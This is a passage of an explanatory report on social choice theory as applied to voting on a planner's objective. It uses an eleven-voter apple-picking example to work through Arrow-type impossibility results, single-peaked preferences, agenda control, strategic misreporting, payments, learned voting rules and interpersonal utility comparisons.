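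Unrestricted domain looks easier to relax. Arrow noted that if selfish people are dividing something among themselves, a rule need not handle profiles in which some of them want less. Induced preferences over the three welfare functions are also restricted. If everyone were better off under one set of rules than under another, the sum, the product and the minimum would all be higher, as long as utilities are positive. A perfect planner would therefore never choose the worse set for any of the three objectives, so no profile could arise in which everyone prefers one of these objectives to another. That restriction still allows cycles, as in the eleven-voter example, where the planner is perfect. Voters can also misjudge what the planner will do, so the rule still needs a result for ballots that accurate voters would never cast.

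Weakening the ordering condition helps little. One could require only strict preferences to be consistent, so that x above y and y above z implies x above z, and let ties behave less regularly. Allan Gibbard showed that any rule meeting this weaker requirement and the rest of Arrow's conditions gives some group of voters the power to impose anything they all strictly prefer, and gives each of them a veto over strict collective preferences. No objective in the example has unanimous support against another, so if all eleven voters belonged to this group, the result would be a three-way tie and the planner would still have no objective.

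### Choosing one winner instead of a ranking

The planner needs only one objective, not a ranking, so a social choice function, which picks only a winner, is enough. But these functions face a limit similar to Arrow's. Eitan Muller and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1977 that, with three or more alternatives, any social choice function that meets two conditions is dictatorial, meaning that the same voter's first choice always wins. *Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem* (Reny, 2001) states a version for strict rankings. Its first condition is that an objective wins if every voter ranks it first. The second is monotonicity: if x wins, and some voters then change their rankings without moving x below anything it was above, x still wins.

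All three rules violate monotonicity. Plurality selects U, but if B's members swap N and E, E wins, although U's position has not changed on any ballot. Borda selects N, but if B's members swap E and U, U wins, although N has not moved. Sequential voting, starting with U against N, selects E. But if two members of A swap U and N, N beats U by 6 to 5 and then E by 9 to 2, although E has not moved on any ballot.

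A function that meets both conditions contains a collective ranking. We can compare U and E by moving both to the top of every ballot, keeping each voter's order between them, and seeing which wins. One of the two must win. If N won, it would still win after every voter put U first, because N would not have fallen below anything new, and that would break the first condition. By monotonicity, the result also cannot depend on how voters order the other objectives. If any three objectives are at the top of every ballot, one of them must win, and it also wins its comparison with each of the other two, because moving a rival down cannot make it lose. The comparisons therefore cannot form a cycle, so the function ranks every pair consistently, as Arrow required.

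Reny shows the connection by printing proofs of the two theorems side by side, in nearly the same words. Each proof starts with every voter ranking a first and b last, then raises b on one ballot after another. At some voter's ballot, the outcome switches from a to b, and the remaining steps show that this voter is a dictator.

Whether the theorem should worry a designer depends on whether monotonicity is a reasonable requirement, and it is a stronger one than its name suggests. Gaining first choices never hurts an objective under plurality, but plurality still fails monotonicity, which also requires a winner to keep winning when voters who oppose it reorder the other objectives. If B's members join C's in ranking E first, E has a majority of first choices, and it is hard to see why U should still win. The main argument for monotonicity is that any rule that gives voters no reason to misreport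 their preferences must satisfy it.

### Objectives on a line

With only two objectives on the ballot, neither theorem applies and majority vote works well. But someone has to choose the two, and that choice can decide the winner. In the example, U wins if E is left off the ballot, N wins if U is left off, and E wins if N is left off.

A less arbitrary restriction is that the objectives lie on a line and every voter's preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each voter has one ideal point and likes objectives less the further they lie from it on either side. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of voters, majority voting then never cycles, and the median voter's ideal beats every other option.

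Suppose that the seven values from the apple-picking game are the participants' ideal settings of η, the weight on the total harvest, and that preferences are single-peaked. The ideals are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The median, 0.5, wins a majority vote against any other weight, because the four people with ideals of 0.5 or less prefer it to anything higher, and the four with ideals of 0.5 or more prefer it to anything lower. The average is also 0.5, but only by coincidence. If the three highest ideals were all 1, the average would be about 0.59, and 0.5 would still beat it by four votes to three. With an even number of voters, majority votes can tie, but a designer can restore the median's majority by adding one fixed "phantom" ballot. The median rule also gives nobody a reason to misreport their ideal, as long as preferences are single-peaked.

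Trade-offs between two goals can produce such a line. Meirowitz, Pi and Ringgenberg (2021), in *Voting for Socially Responsible Corporate Policies*, study shareholders who want a firm both to make money and to pollute less. Shareholder i values an amount x₁ of the first good and x₂ of the second at

x₁^αᵢ × x₂^(1 − αᵢ),

where αᵢ is between 0 and 1 and measures how much i cares about money. The firm can afford any combination with β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ ≤ 1, where β₁ and β₂ are the costs of the two goods. Because everyone wants more of both, only combinations that use the whole budget matter, and these form a line. Shareholder i's ideal point on it is x₁ = αᵢ/β₁ and x₂ = (1 − αᵢ)/β₂. Preferences along the line are single-peaked, so the ideal of the shareholder with the median α wins.

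The apple-picking game's objective also combines two goals, but its participants care about their own rewards, so their induced preferences over η need not have a single peak. The payoff table is enough to show this. Suppose the planner maximises

η × sum + (1 − η) × minimum,

and that U, N and E are the only rules available. Their sums are 72, 60 and 46, and their minimums are 1, 3 and 4. The planner switches from E to N when 14η = 1 − η, at η = 1/15, and from N to U when 12η = 2(1 − η), at η = 1/7.

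| Weight η | Planner's rules | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.067 | E | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.067 to 0.143 | N | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| above 0.143 | U | 12 | 1 | 4 |

A's utility rises along the scale and B's rises and then falls, so both have single-peaked preferences apart from the flat stretches. C's utility falls from 5 to 3 and then rises to 4. The median voter is in B and wants N, but N loses to U by 7 to 4 because C's members prefer the far end of the scale to the middle. The same cycle appears among the values of η, with one majority preferring 0.5 to 0.1, another preferring 0.1 to 0.05, and a third preferring 0.05 to 0.5.

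Morreau (2014), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, points out that Condorcet's cyclic profile is not single-peaked however the options are ordered along a line. With three options, single-peaked voters never rank the middle one last. In the cycle, each option is some voter's last choice, so none can go in the middle. The p-mean scale also puts N between E and U, so the cycle is not single-peaked on it either.

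C's preferences would have two peaks even if the planner blended the rules instead of switching suddenly between them, so that C's utility slid smoothly from 5 to 3 and back up to 4. If voters cared only about the sum and the minimum, the switches would leave each voter with a single peak. N's minimum of 3 is higher than the roughly 2.4 that a mixture of E and U would offer at the same sum, so a voter who wants more of both goals, and never likes a mixture less than the worse of its ingredients, would never rank N last. The same holds in general, because a planner that maximises a weighted sum chooses only outcomes at least as good as such mixtures.

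The switches make η misleading to vote on. Moving η from 0.14 to 0.15 cuts the utility of each member of B from 6 to 1, while moving it from 0.15 to 1 changes nothing. Voters could disagree over whether to set η to 0.3 or 0.9, even though both values give the planner the same rules.

A change in what people care about can make their preferences single-peaked again. The inequality aversion considered earlier removed the cycle this way, because once C's members prefer N to U, all three groups have single-peaked preferences over η. Deliberation might have a similar effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence from Christian List and colleagues (2013) that discussion sometimes brings preferences closer to being single-peaked. This can happen without agreement, since people only need to order the options along the same line.

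### Two or more weights

Suppose the orchard's participants also want the planner to leave apples on the trees for the future, which gives the objective a third goal. If the three weights must add up to 100%, the two that voters choose determine the third, so the possible objectives form a triangle instead of a line.

In two or more dimensions, a majority winner almost never exists. Charles Plott derived the basic condition for one in 1967, and Meirowitz and colleagues derive a version for their shareholders. With an odd number of voters who all have different preferences, a point is unbeaten only if it is one voter's ideal and the others divide into pairs who want to move away from it in exactly opposite directions. Any proposed move then gains at most one vote from each pair, and the voter at the centre opposes it.

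Two voters rarely want to move in exactly opposite directions unless there are only two goals. With k goals and a fixed budget, it takes k − 1 numbers to describe the direction and strength of a voter's wish to move, so two unrelated voters take 2(k − 1). If the second voter must want to move in exactly the opposite direction to the first, only the strength of the second voter's wish is free, so the pair takes (k − 1) + 1 = k numbers. For k = 2, the two counts are equal, so opposite pairs are common. For k = 3, an opposite pair has three free numbers instead of four, and even a tiny change in one voter's preferences normally means the two are no longer exactly opposed.

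Meirowitz and colleagues give an example with three voters whose weights on profit, pollution and employee satisfaction are (0.34, 0.33, 0.33), (0.33, 0.43, 0.24) and (0.35, 0.25, 0.40). Their ideals lie almost on a straight line. If they lay exactly on one, the middle voter's ideal would win. Because they don't, every policy the firm could adopt would lose a majority vote to some alternative.

In 1976 Richard McKelvey proved that if voters judge options by distance from their ideals and no option is unbeaten, a series of majority votes can lead from any starting point to any other. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore influence where the votes end up. In a short example within the triangle of weights, three voters each want 60% on a different goal and 20% on each of the other two. The current objective weights all three goals equally. The table gives the distance between each voter's ideal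 and each option in percentage points, so lower numbers are better.

| Weights on total, minimum and trees | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33, 33, 33 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| 45, 45, 10 | 31 | 31 | 61 |
| 60, 20, 20 | 0 | 57 | 57 |

Voter 1 sets the agenda. A direct proposal of 60, 20, 20 would lose to the equal weights by two votes to one. So Voter 1 first proposes 45, 45, 10, which Voter 2 also prefers to equal weights. Then Voter 1 proposes 60, 20, 20, and Voter 3 votes for it because it raises the weight on trees from 10% to 20%. After two majority votes, Voter 1 has the weights they wanted, and both of the others are much worse off than at the start.

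McKelvey's theorem assumes an unlimited space, and weights that cannot go below zero may block some routes. Voters can also look ahead. If Voter 2 knew what the second proposal would be, they would reject the first one, and the equal weights would survive both votes. The agenda setter's power therefore depends partly on keeping the later proposals secret. Publishing the full list and order of votes in advance would weaken that power.

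A setter who can make only one proposal has less control over the outcome. Meirowitz and colleagues analyse a chief executive who can make a single proposal against the status quo, and find that the executive has strong influence but still needs a proposal that a majority prefers. In the eleven-voter example, suppose N is the current objective and a member of C makes the only proposal. Their favourite, E, would lose to N by 9 to 2, but U, which they also prefer to N, would win by 7 to 4.

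A higher threshold for change would limit the setter further. If it took eight of the eleven votes to replace an objective, E could still lose to N, but neither U nor N could lose to anything, so a planner that already had either one would keep it. The higher threshold removes the cycle but gives great weight to the initial choice, which may not have come from a vote.

### How often cycles occur

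Arrow's theorem shows that every ranking rule fails in some cases, but it doesn't show how often. If voters chose their rankings of three objectives at random, a cycle would occur in 5.6% of profiles with three voters, about 8% with eleven, and 8.8% with a very large number. More objectives would make cycles more frequent.

Real voters do not choose at random. Adrian Van Deemen's 2014 review of earlier studies counted 25 cycles in 265 real elections, or about 9%, though researchers may be more likely to write about an election that has one. T. Nicolaus Tideman and Florenz Plassmann found far fewer, about 0.7%, among 883 three-candidate contests extracted from ranked-ballot elections. An and Du (2026) write in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that the guarantees of social choice theory usually concern the worst case and ignore how real preferences are distributed, so they can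 rule out methods that work well on realistic data. They add that methods tuned to such data can fail badly when the data change or people act strategically.

Evidence from elections may understate the risk of voting cycles for a planner that redistributes income. Candidates often differ along a rough left-right line, whereas income can go to any combination of people. If three selfish people divide a fixed sum by majority vote, every division loses to another, because some pair can always gain by taking the third person's share and splitting it. Voting on objectives limits this problem because the sum, the product and the minimum treat everyone alike, so a majority cannot write its own members into the formula as winners. But groups can still work out which formula favours them, and the eleven voters reach a cycle even with only these three formulas.

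A designer who expects few cycles can use a rule that picks the objective that beats every other by majority, if there is one, and otherwise uses a fallback. One common fallback selects the objective whose worst defeat is the narrowest. In the example, U's worst defeat is by one vote, N's by three and E's by seven, so the planner would maximise the sum. The designer could also rotate the objectives over several rounds. When one objective beats all the others, removing a losing one from the ballot never changes the winner, so a removal can change the winner only in profiles that contain a cycle.

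## How voters gain by misreporting

So far, this report has assumed that all voters vote honestly. A voter who can guess how the others will vote may do better by misreporting, and the planner is unlikely to detect it. In the apple-picking game, Zhang and colleagues hide the participants' true rewards from the planner, so it cannot check the selfishness values they report.

### Exaggeration under the averaging rule

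Suppose five participants have ideal values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 for η, the weight on the total harvest, and each is less satisfied the further η is from their ideal. If they all report their ideals, the average is 0.42. If the participant whose ideal is 0.6 reports 1 instead, the average rises to 0.50, which is closer to that ideal.

Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, derive the best report for any voter in this position. With n equally weighted voters, let b be the voter's ideal and S the sum of everyone else's reports divided by n. By reporting something between 0 and 1, the voter can move the average anywhere from S to S + 1/n. The best report is therefore:

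- 0 if b is below S
- n(b − S) if b lies between S and S + 1/n, which makes the average exactly b
- 1 if b is above S + 1/n

For the participant at 0.6, S is 0.30 and the highest average they can reach is 0.50, so their best report is 1. By the same calculation, the participant at 0.9 should also report 1, and the other three should report 0. If all five do this, the average is 0.4. Nobody can then gain by changing only their own report, because the three who want a lower η already report 0 and the two who want a higher one already report 1.

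No other value of η can be an equilibrium. In equilibrium, everyone whose ideal is above the result must report 1, and everyone whose ideal is below it must report 0. If the result were above 0.4, at most two participants would report more than 0, so the average would be at most 0.4. If it were below 0.4, at least two would report 1, so the average would be at least 0.4.

The participant at 0.6 ends up slightly worse off than if everyone had been honest, because the result is 0.40 instead of 0.42. In other groups, exaggeration moves the result much more. With ideals of 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.55 and 0.55, the honest average is 0.28, but the equilibrium is again 0.4. The reports also show only which side of 0.4 each participant is on, not how far away.

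People learn to exaggerate quickly. *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021) reports an experiment in which 120 people, in groups of five, voted on how to divide 100 units of money among three projects. Each person had an assigned ideal division and earned more the closer the result came to it. When the votes were averaged, fewer than 6% of them were honest. When participants knew only their own ideal and the results of earlier rounds, the honest share fell from 21% in the first round to 2% in the fifth.

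Renault and Trannoy nevertheless defend averaging because it can protect minorities. If four participants want η to be 0 and three want it to be 1, the median is 0 and the three get nothing. The average is about 0.43, and nobody can shift it by exaggerating because everyone's preference is already at an extreme. Some tax systems already use averaging. For example, French companies that pay a training tax can choose which institution receives their money, so the overall division is an average of their choices, weighted by how much each pays.

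### Moulin's medians

The median of the five ideals is 0.3. If the participant at 0.6 reports 1, the median stays at 0.3. They could only lower it, by reporting less than 0.3. The participants at 0.1 and 0.2 could only raise it, by reporting more than 0.3, and the participant at 0.3 already has their ideal.

The median is therefore strategyproof here, meaning that no voter can gain by misreporting. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 which other rules share this property when voters have single-peaked preferences over a known line. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) gives his theorem for rules that treat all voters alike and never pick an option if everyone prefers another. Such a rule is strategyproof if and only if it takes the median of the voters' n ideals and n − 1 phantom ballots, which the designer fills in before the vote. These rules also prevent groups from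 gaining by misreporting together.

For the five participants, the designer has four phantom ballots to place.

| Phantom ballots | Result | Equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.1 | The lowest ideal |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.3 | The ordinary median |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.4 | Averaging, after everyone has exaggerated |

The match in the last row follows from a result by Renault and Trannoy, who prove that exaggeration under averaging always leads to the median of the ideals and the values 1/n, 2/n, ..., (n − 1)/n. A designer who likes how averaging treats minorities can add those values as phantom ballots, take the median, and get the same result from honest reports. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021) credits Freeman and colleagues with proving that this is the only continuous, strategyproof rule that treats voters alike and is proportional.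 In the example with four participants at 0 and three at 1, a proportional rule sets η to 0.43, the share of participants at 1.

When preferences are not single-peaked, voters can gain by misreporting even if the median vote is used. Suppose the eleven voters from the payoff table choose η from 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, which lead the planner to E, N and U. If everyone votes honestly, the median is 0.1 and the planner imposes N, which C's members like least. If one member of C reports 0.5 instead of 0.05, the median becomes 0.5, the planner imposes U, and that voter's utility rises from 3 to 4.

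Medians also may not add up to 100% when there are three or more weights to set. If three voters want to divide 100% among three goals as (50, 50, 0), (50, 0, 50) and (0, 50, 50), the median for each goal is 50 and the total is 150%. Puppe and Rollmann tested a rule that scales the medians up or down until they add up to 100, but scaling lets voters gain by misreporting again. In one of their groups, honest reports would have led to a division of (12.5, 12.5, 75). A participant whose ideal was (20, 20, 60) could have obtained that division by reporting (35, 35, 30).

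None of the participants in that position found the lie. Still, only 19% of votes under the scaled median were honest, even though honesty was part of an equilibrium for 18 of the 20 combinations of role and group. Most of the dishonest votes came from people who could not have improved the result by being honest, and some wrote afterwards that they had wanted to irritate the others. Removing the reward for lying therefore does not guarantee honest votes. Mean payoffs under the scaled median were still about 18% higher than under averaging.

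### False rankings

Voters who rank the objectives can also gain by misreporting. When all eleven voters rank honestly, N wins the Borda count with 13 points to U's 12 and E's 8, and each member of A gets a utility of 6. If two members of A move N from second place to last, N drops to 11 points and E rises to 10. U then wins with 12 points, and each member of A gets a utility of 12 instead of 6.

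Members of A must judge correctly how many of them should lie. If three rank N last, U still wins. If all five do, E wins with 13 points, and A's members get a utility of 4, their worst result. Other voters can also respond. If two members of A lie, three members of B can rank E above N, and E then beats U by 13 points to 12. This raises B's utility from 1 to 4 and leaves A worse off than if everyone had voted honestly.

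In the sequence that starts with U against N, honest voters choose U and then replace it with E. Group A can prevent this by voting for N in the first round, although its members prefer U. N then beats both U and E by 9 to 2, so A gets a utility of 6 instead of 4. Two members of A voting this way would be enough to change the result. Under plurality, the third rule, U wins if everyone is honest, but B's four members can raise their utility from 1 to 4 by voting for E.

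### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A better method of counting rankings would not stop this. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that if at least three alternatives can win and voters may hold any ranking, every social choice function that is not dictatorial has some profile in which a voter gains by misreporting.

The proof can build on the Muller–Satterthwaite theorem from the previous section, which shows that a function is dictatorial if it is monotonic and picks an objective whenever every voter ranks it first. It remains to show that a strategyproof function meets both conditions.

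Suppose x wins, and one voter then changes their ballot without moving x below anything it was above. If the function is not monotonic, such a change can make some other objective, y, win. There are two possibilities:

- The old ballot ranked y above x. A voter whose true ranking is the old one would gain by submitting the new ballot.
- The old ballot ranked x above y. The new ballot must do so too, so a voter whose true ranking is the new one would gain by submitting the old ballot.

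In both cases, somebody could gain by lying, so a strategyproof function must be monotonic. The other condition follows from monotonicity. Since x can win, it wins in some profile. If every voter then moves x to the top, x still wins, however they rearrange the objectives below it.

The theorem does not show how often a voter can gain by misreporting, or whether voters have enough information to find a misreport that helps them. In many profiles, no voter can gain. But a designer cannot know in advance that the voters' true preferences will form one of those profiles.

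### The planner as part of the voting rule

A more capable planner would not solve the problem, because voters care about the rules they will live under, and the theorem applies to the whole path from ballots to rules. If f turns the ballots into an objective w, and the planner turns w into a set of rules φ(w), then φ(f(ballots)) is itself a social choice function whose alternatives are sets of rules. If at least three sets can result, and voters could rank them in any order, this function is either dictatorial or open to manipulation, however well the planner learns.

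The planner's learning can itself create the incentive to misreport. Before the planner discovered E, it could impose only U or N, and a majority vote between two results gives nobody a reason to lie. Learning how to achieve E adds a third possible result, which makes manipulation possible.

Gibbard's version of the theorem applies to any process in which people's actions determine the outcome, including those without ballots, such as a long questionnaire or software that infers people's preferences from what they do. It shows that unless one person can dictate the result, somebody will sometimes have no strategy that is best regardless of what the others do.

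Relaxing the assumption that voters could hold any ranking is a more promising way to prevent misreporting. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* describes models of income tax in which voters' preferences follow their incomes. If one voter prefers a higher tax rate to a lower one, everyone with a smaller income does too, because they gain more from redistribution. With an odd number of voters, the majority then agrees with the median earner on every pair of rates, and a rule that picks this person's favourite rate is strategyproof. This may work for a planner that sets a single rate, but a planner that sets seven can help middle earners at the expense of both rich and poor, which breaks the pattern. The eleven voters do not fit the pattern in any order, because their majority preferences form a cycle and the pattern rules out cycles.

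### Lotteries and payments

A designer could make the result depend partly on chance. In 1977 Gibbard extended his analysis to rules that convert rankings into a lottery over the alternatives. Under such a rule, a voter gains by misreporting if it raises their expected utility. Gibbard proved that a strategyproof rule of this kind must be a random mixture of rules, each of which either depends on only one voter's ballot or has only two possible results.

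For example, the designer could draw one ballot at random and use its first choice. U would then win with probability 5/11, N with 4/11 and E with 2/11. The designer could also draw two objectives at random and hold a majority vote between them, which would give each of the three a one-third chance. But if tax revenue is also on the ballot, the draw may match it against the minimum, and tax revenue would win even though all eleven voters prefer the product. If a rule must never choose an objective when everyone prefers another, only drawing a ballot at random remains, though some ballots may have a higher chance than others. Aanund Hylland reached the same conclusion in 1980 for ballots that report utilities instead of rankings.

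Drawing a ballot is fair in a sense, but it would sometimes give the planner an objective that only C's two members rank first. The next round's draw could change the objective even if nobody had changed their mind, and the planner would have to start adapting again.

Payments are a more powerful deterrent. Suppose the utilities in the payoff table are amounts of money. Each voter reports how much each set of rules is worth to them, the designer picks the rules with the highest total, and each voter pays for any loss their report causes the others. With honest reports, U wins with 72 and nobody pays. If a member of B claims that N is worth 26 to them instead of 6, N wins with 80. The other voters' totals are 71 for U and 54 for N, so this voter pays 17 to gain 5.

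Two members of B can avoid the payment by both making the same claim. N's total is then 100. If either one left, N would still beat U by 74 to 71, so neither changes the result alone and neither pays.

Choosing the highest total means using the utilitarian objective, so the payment scheme already fixes the welfare function that voters were supposed to choose. Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that, with at least three alternatives and no restrictions on how people value them, any strategyproof rule with payments must maximise a weighted sum of the reported values, possibly with a fixed bonus for each alternative. Payments therefore cannot make a vote strategyproof if its result might be that the planner maximises the minimum.

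### Whether voters can find a profitable lie

Since some lies will always benefit the voter, a designer might try to make them hard to find. Computer scientists have studied this idea since 1989, when John Bartholdi and colleagues showed that finding a successful lie is NP-hard under some voting rules, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Under Borda, one voter can easily find their best lie, but the problem is NP-hard for two voters who have to coordinate.

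Computational hardness does little to prevent misreporting when the ballot is short. With three objectives, a voter has only five false rankings to try, and two members of A have 36 combinations of ballots between them. NP-hardness also describes the worst case, and typical cases may be easy. Predicting what the planner would do with each objective is probably harder for a voter than searching for a useful false ranking. If the designer publishes the planner's rules before the vote, both honest and dishonest voters can make better choices.

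A voter who wants to lie also needs to know something about the other ballots. *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information* (Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, 2024) reports on over 100,000 neural networks trained to manipulate eight voting methods in elections with 5 to 21 voters and three to six candidates. Each network received one of six kinds of partial information about the other votes. Many learned to manipulate Borda profitably. The networks did much worse against instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices. A manipulator with full information can often exploit that method too.

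Minimax and Split Cycle were the most resistant to misreporting overall. Minimax, the fallback rule from the previous section, picks the objective whose worst defeat is the narrowest. Split Cycle ignores the narrowest majority in each cycle. Both select U from the eleven honest ballots. B's members can still replace U with E by ranking E above N, but under Minimax all four must do so to be certain of success, whereas two members of A are enough under Borda.

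Human voters often don't misreport their preferences even when they could gain by it. Kube and Puppe (2008), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, ran Borda elections among 144 people in committees of three. One member of each committee knew the others' preferences and could get their own favourite elected by misreporting, provided that the others voted honestly. Only 11% to 17% of these informed members did so. When they also saw how the others had actually voted, about half of those who could improve the result for themselves by misreporting did so.

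The remaining ballots were not all honest. When informed members knew the others' preferences but not their votes, nearly half ranked the likely winner higher than it stood in their true preferences. It was usually their second choice, and they wanted to make sure it won even if somebody voted unpredictably. They were not trying to change the winner, but their ballots would have misled a designer who read them as true preferences.

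Keeping voters' information secret does least to prevent misreporting when reports are averaged. Puppe and Rollmann's participants knew nothing about one another and still learned to exaggerate within five rounds, because they needed only the last result and their own report. Under Borda, voters need more detail, and publishing results during the vote can supply it. *Lie on the Fly* (Naamani-Dery, Obraztsova and colleagues, 2019) studied a system that asks voters to compare two options at a time and reveals which options can still win. Voters could lie, but could not contradict their earlier answers. In tests on four real data sets, such lies were rare and had little effect on the winner. The system could make them rarer still by avoiding risky questions, but it then had to ask more questions overall. People who compare outcomes to train a reward model may have similar opportunities to lie.

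One ballot is less likely to decide a ranked vote when the electorate is large. If each of the eleven voters became a thousand, N would lead U by 1,000 points under Borda, and a single member of A could not change the result. An organised campaign could still succeed if between 1,001 and 3,999 of A's 5,000 members ranked N last, but if more than 4,000 did, E would win.

Under averaging, every report moves the result at least slightly, so voters can still gain by exaggerating in a large electorate. Renault and Trannoy show that, when voters have equal weight, the equilibrium result in a large electorate approaches the value of η that equals the share of voters who want a higher value. Suppose the voters' ideals are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. The share who want more than η is 1 − 2η, so the equilibrium is 1/3, while both the honest average and the median are 0.25.

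### Training a voting rule against dishonest voters

A designer can train a voting rule instead of choosing a known one. In *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs*, Li, Shah and Giusti (2026) used a neural network that takes voters' scores for the candidates and gives each candidate a probability of winning. The network's structure guarantees that it treats all voters alike and all candidates alike. A second network rewrites some voters' ballots to increase those voters' own utility. The two networks train together, so the voting rule learns to choose good outcomes even when about a fifth of the voters are strategic.

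Strategic voting reduced welfare under every objective that Li and colleagues tested. When voters knew only their own utilities, or everyone's utilities, training the rule jointly with strategic voters recovered a significant part of the loss compared with a rule trained only on honest votes. The researchers then froze the trained rule and trained new strategic voters against it. In many settings, including all those in which voters knew only their own utilities, the new voters did no better than those the rule had trained with. But when voters knew what the honest result would have been, they could still exploit the rule in some cases.

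A test like this is only as good as its search for lies. An and Du describe a similar problem in learned auctions, where designers penalise a network for regret, the most that a bidder could gain by misreporting:

regret = (utility from the best lie) − (utility from an honest report).

To measure regret, the designer has to find the lie that gains a bidder the most. If the search misses it, the measured regret is too low, and the auction can look safe in training but fail against a bidder who finds a better lie. Some designs avoid this by structuring the network so that bidders can't gain by lying, though that limits which auctions it can represent.

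Li and colleagues also had to specify what counted as a good outcome. They trained separate voting rules to maximise the sum, the product and the minimum of utilities. If one of these rules were used to choose among the same three objectives, it would already be biased towards the one it was trained to maximise. A trained rule may therefore be better suited to a vote on concrete rules or rival planners than to a vote on objectives.

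### Misleading the planner through behaviour

Participants can also influence the planner without lying on their ballots. The planner learns which rules work from how people respond to them, so participants can distort what it learns by changing how they behave.

In the earlier tax example, a worker earning 10 coins an hour works 10(1 − t) hours at tax rate t, so a planner that maximises revenue sets the rate at 50%. This leaves the worker with a gain of 12.5 coins after subtracting tax and the unpleasantness of work.

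Suppose the worker instead works 10(1 − 2t) hours during the planner's trials, as if taxes discouraged them twice as much. Revenue appears to be 100t(1 − 2t), which is highest at 25%, so the planner sets that rate. Even if the worker has to keep up the pretence forever, they work 5 hours and gain 25 coins net, twice as much as before. If they can stop pretending once the planner has settled on a rate, they work 7.5 hours and gain about 28. The planner collects 12.5 coins in the first case and 18.75 in the second, instead of 25.

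Pretending reduces the worker's net gain while the trials last. At a trial rate of 40%, for example, the worker works 2 hours instead of 6, and their net gain is 10 coins instead of 18. Whether pretending is worthwhile depends on how many trials there are and how long the final rules will stand.

The gain from pretending also depends on how much influence the worker has. If n identical workers pay the same rate and one of them pretends, the planner's best estimate of the rate is n/(2(n + 1)). With 100 workers, one pretender lowers the rate only from 50% to 49.5%. The pretender alone bears the loss from pretending, while everybody shares the benefit. A large population therefore protects better against misreporting here than it does under averaging, unless people coordinate or a rule affects only a few of them. In the AI Economist, for example, only one of the four participants, a builder,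 earned enough to face the rate on 204 to 510 coins, so the planner could learn about responses to that rate only from that builder.

Simulations can easily miss this behaviour. In simulations where Gasztowtt and colleagues reset the participants at every trial, the participants could learn to respond to a tax but not to sacrifice income in one trial to get a lower tax in the next. Real people remember earlier trials and may know that the planner is still learning.

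Some objectives are easier to manipulate than others. Suppose the eleven voters choose the minimum. The planner should impose E, under which nobody gets less than 4. During the trial of E, one member of A works less or hides some income, so the planner measures their utility as 2. The lowest utility under E now appears to be 2, below the 3 under N, so the planner imposes N. Everyone in A gets 6 instead of 4, even though A lost the vote. Underreporting in the trial of E would achieve nothing under the sum, since U already has the highest total, and in general one person's false figure changes a sum only by the size of the error.

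## Using strength of preference to choose a policy

The eleven voters' rankings do not show that a switch from N to U would give each member of A 6 more units of utility and each member of B 5 fewer. If a unit of utility meant the same for everyone, the planner could compare A's total gain of 30 with B's total loss of 20. Arrow's theorem covers only rankings, so its framework excludes this comparison.

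### Comparing one person with another

In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen replaced the rankings in Arrow's framework with utilities. He proved that the impossibility remains even if the utilities show how strongly each person feels, as long as nobody can compare one person's numbers with another's. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (Baccelli, 2022) quotes Sen's remark that "cardinality alone seems to kill no dragons". The impossibility remains because independence lets the collective order of U and N depend only on each voter's two numbers for U and N. If a voter's scale has no fixed zero or unit, 12 and 6 contain no more information than 100 and 99.

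Arrow's impossibility result no longer holds once some comparisons of utility between people are meaningful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that ranking policies by the lowest utility any person gets meets all of Arrow's other conditions if people's levels of utility are comparable, and that ranking them by the sum of utilities does so if people's gains and losses are comparable. Baccelli adds ranking by the product of utilities, which requires only that utilities be positive and that each person's scale have a meaningful zero.

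| Objective | What it needs | Change that never affects the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | A common unit | Adding a constant to one person's utilities |
| Product | A meaningful zero for each person | Multiplying one person's utilities by a positive number |
| Minimum | Comparable levels | Applying the same increasing formula to everyone's utilities |

Suppose the planner measures the utilities of one member of B in units a quarter as large, so that they become 4, 24 and 16 under U, N and E instead of 1, 6 and 4. The sums change from 72, 60 and 46 to 75, 78 and 58, so a utilitarian planner switches from U to N. A Nash planner still chooses N, as in the earlier example where C's units changed.

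The product depends instead on where each person's zero of utility is set. If the planner adds 2 to the utility of each member of B, perhaps to count a benefit they receive under any rules, the product for U rises to about 322 million and the product for N to 287 million, so the Nash planner switches from N to U. The utilitarian planner keeps its choice, because all three sums rise by 8.

Even when utilities are comparable, the designer must still choose among several acceptable formulas. Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers showed in 1978 that if both levels and gains are comparable, a few further fairness conditions leave only two: the sum and a refined minimum that breaks ties by looking at the next worst-off person. In the eleven-voter example, the sum leads to U and the refined minimum leads to E, so A and B would still disagree.

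A designer who doubts that utilities can be compared between people can drop independence instead. One method, relative utilitarianism, rescales each voter's utilities so that their worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1, then adds the results. U gets 6 points, N 5.25 and E 4.4. Suppose the planner then discovers rules Z, which give members of A, B and C utilities of 0, 3 and 4. Everyone prefers E to Z, but adding Z lowers the bottom of the scale for members of A. This raises each member's score for N from 0.25 to 0.5, and N now beats U by 6.5 to 6. Baccelli argues that this method does compare people, because it treats the distance between best and worst options as equal for everyone.

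### Harsanyi's theorem

John Harsanyi reached the sum in 1955 by considering risk. He assumed that each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, that the planner does too, and that the planner is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everybody else is. As Mongin (1994) states the result, the planner's utility must then be a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, plus a constant:

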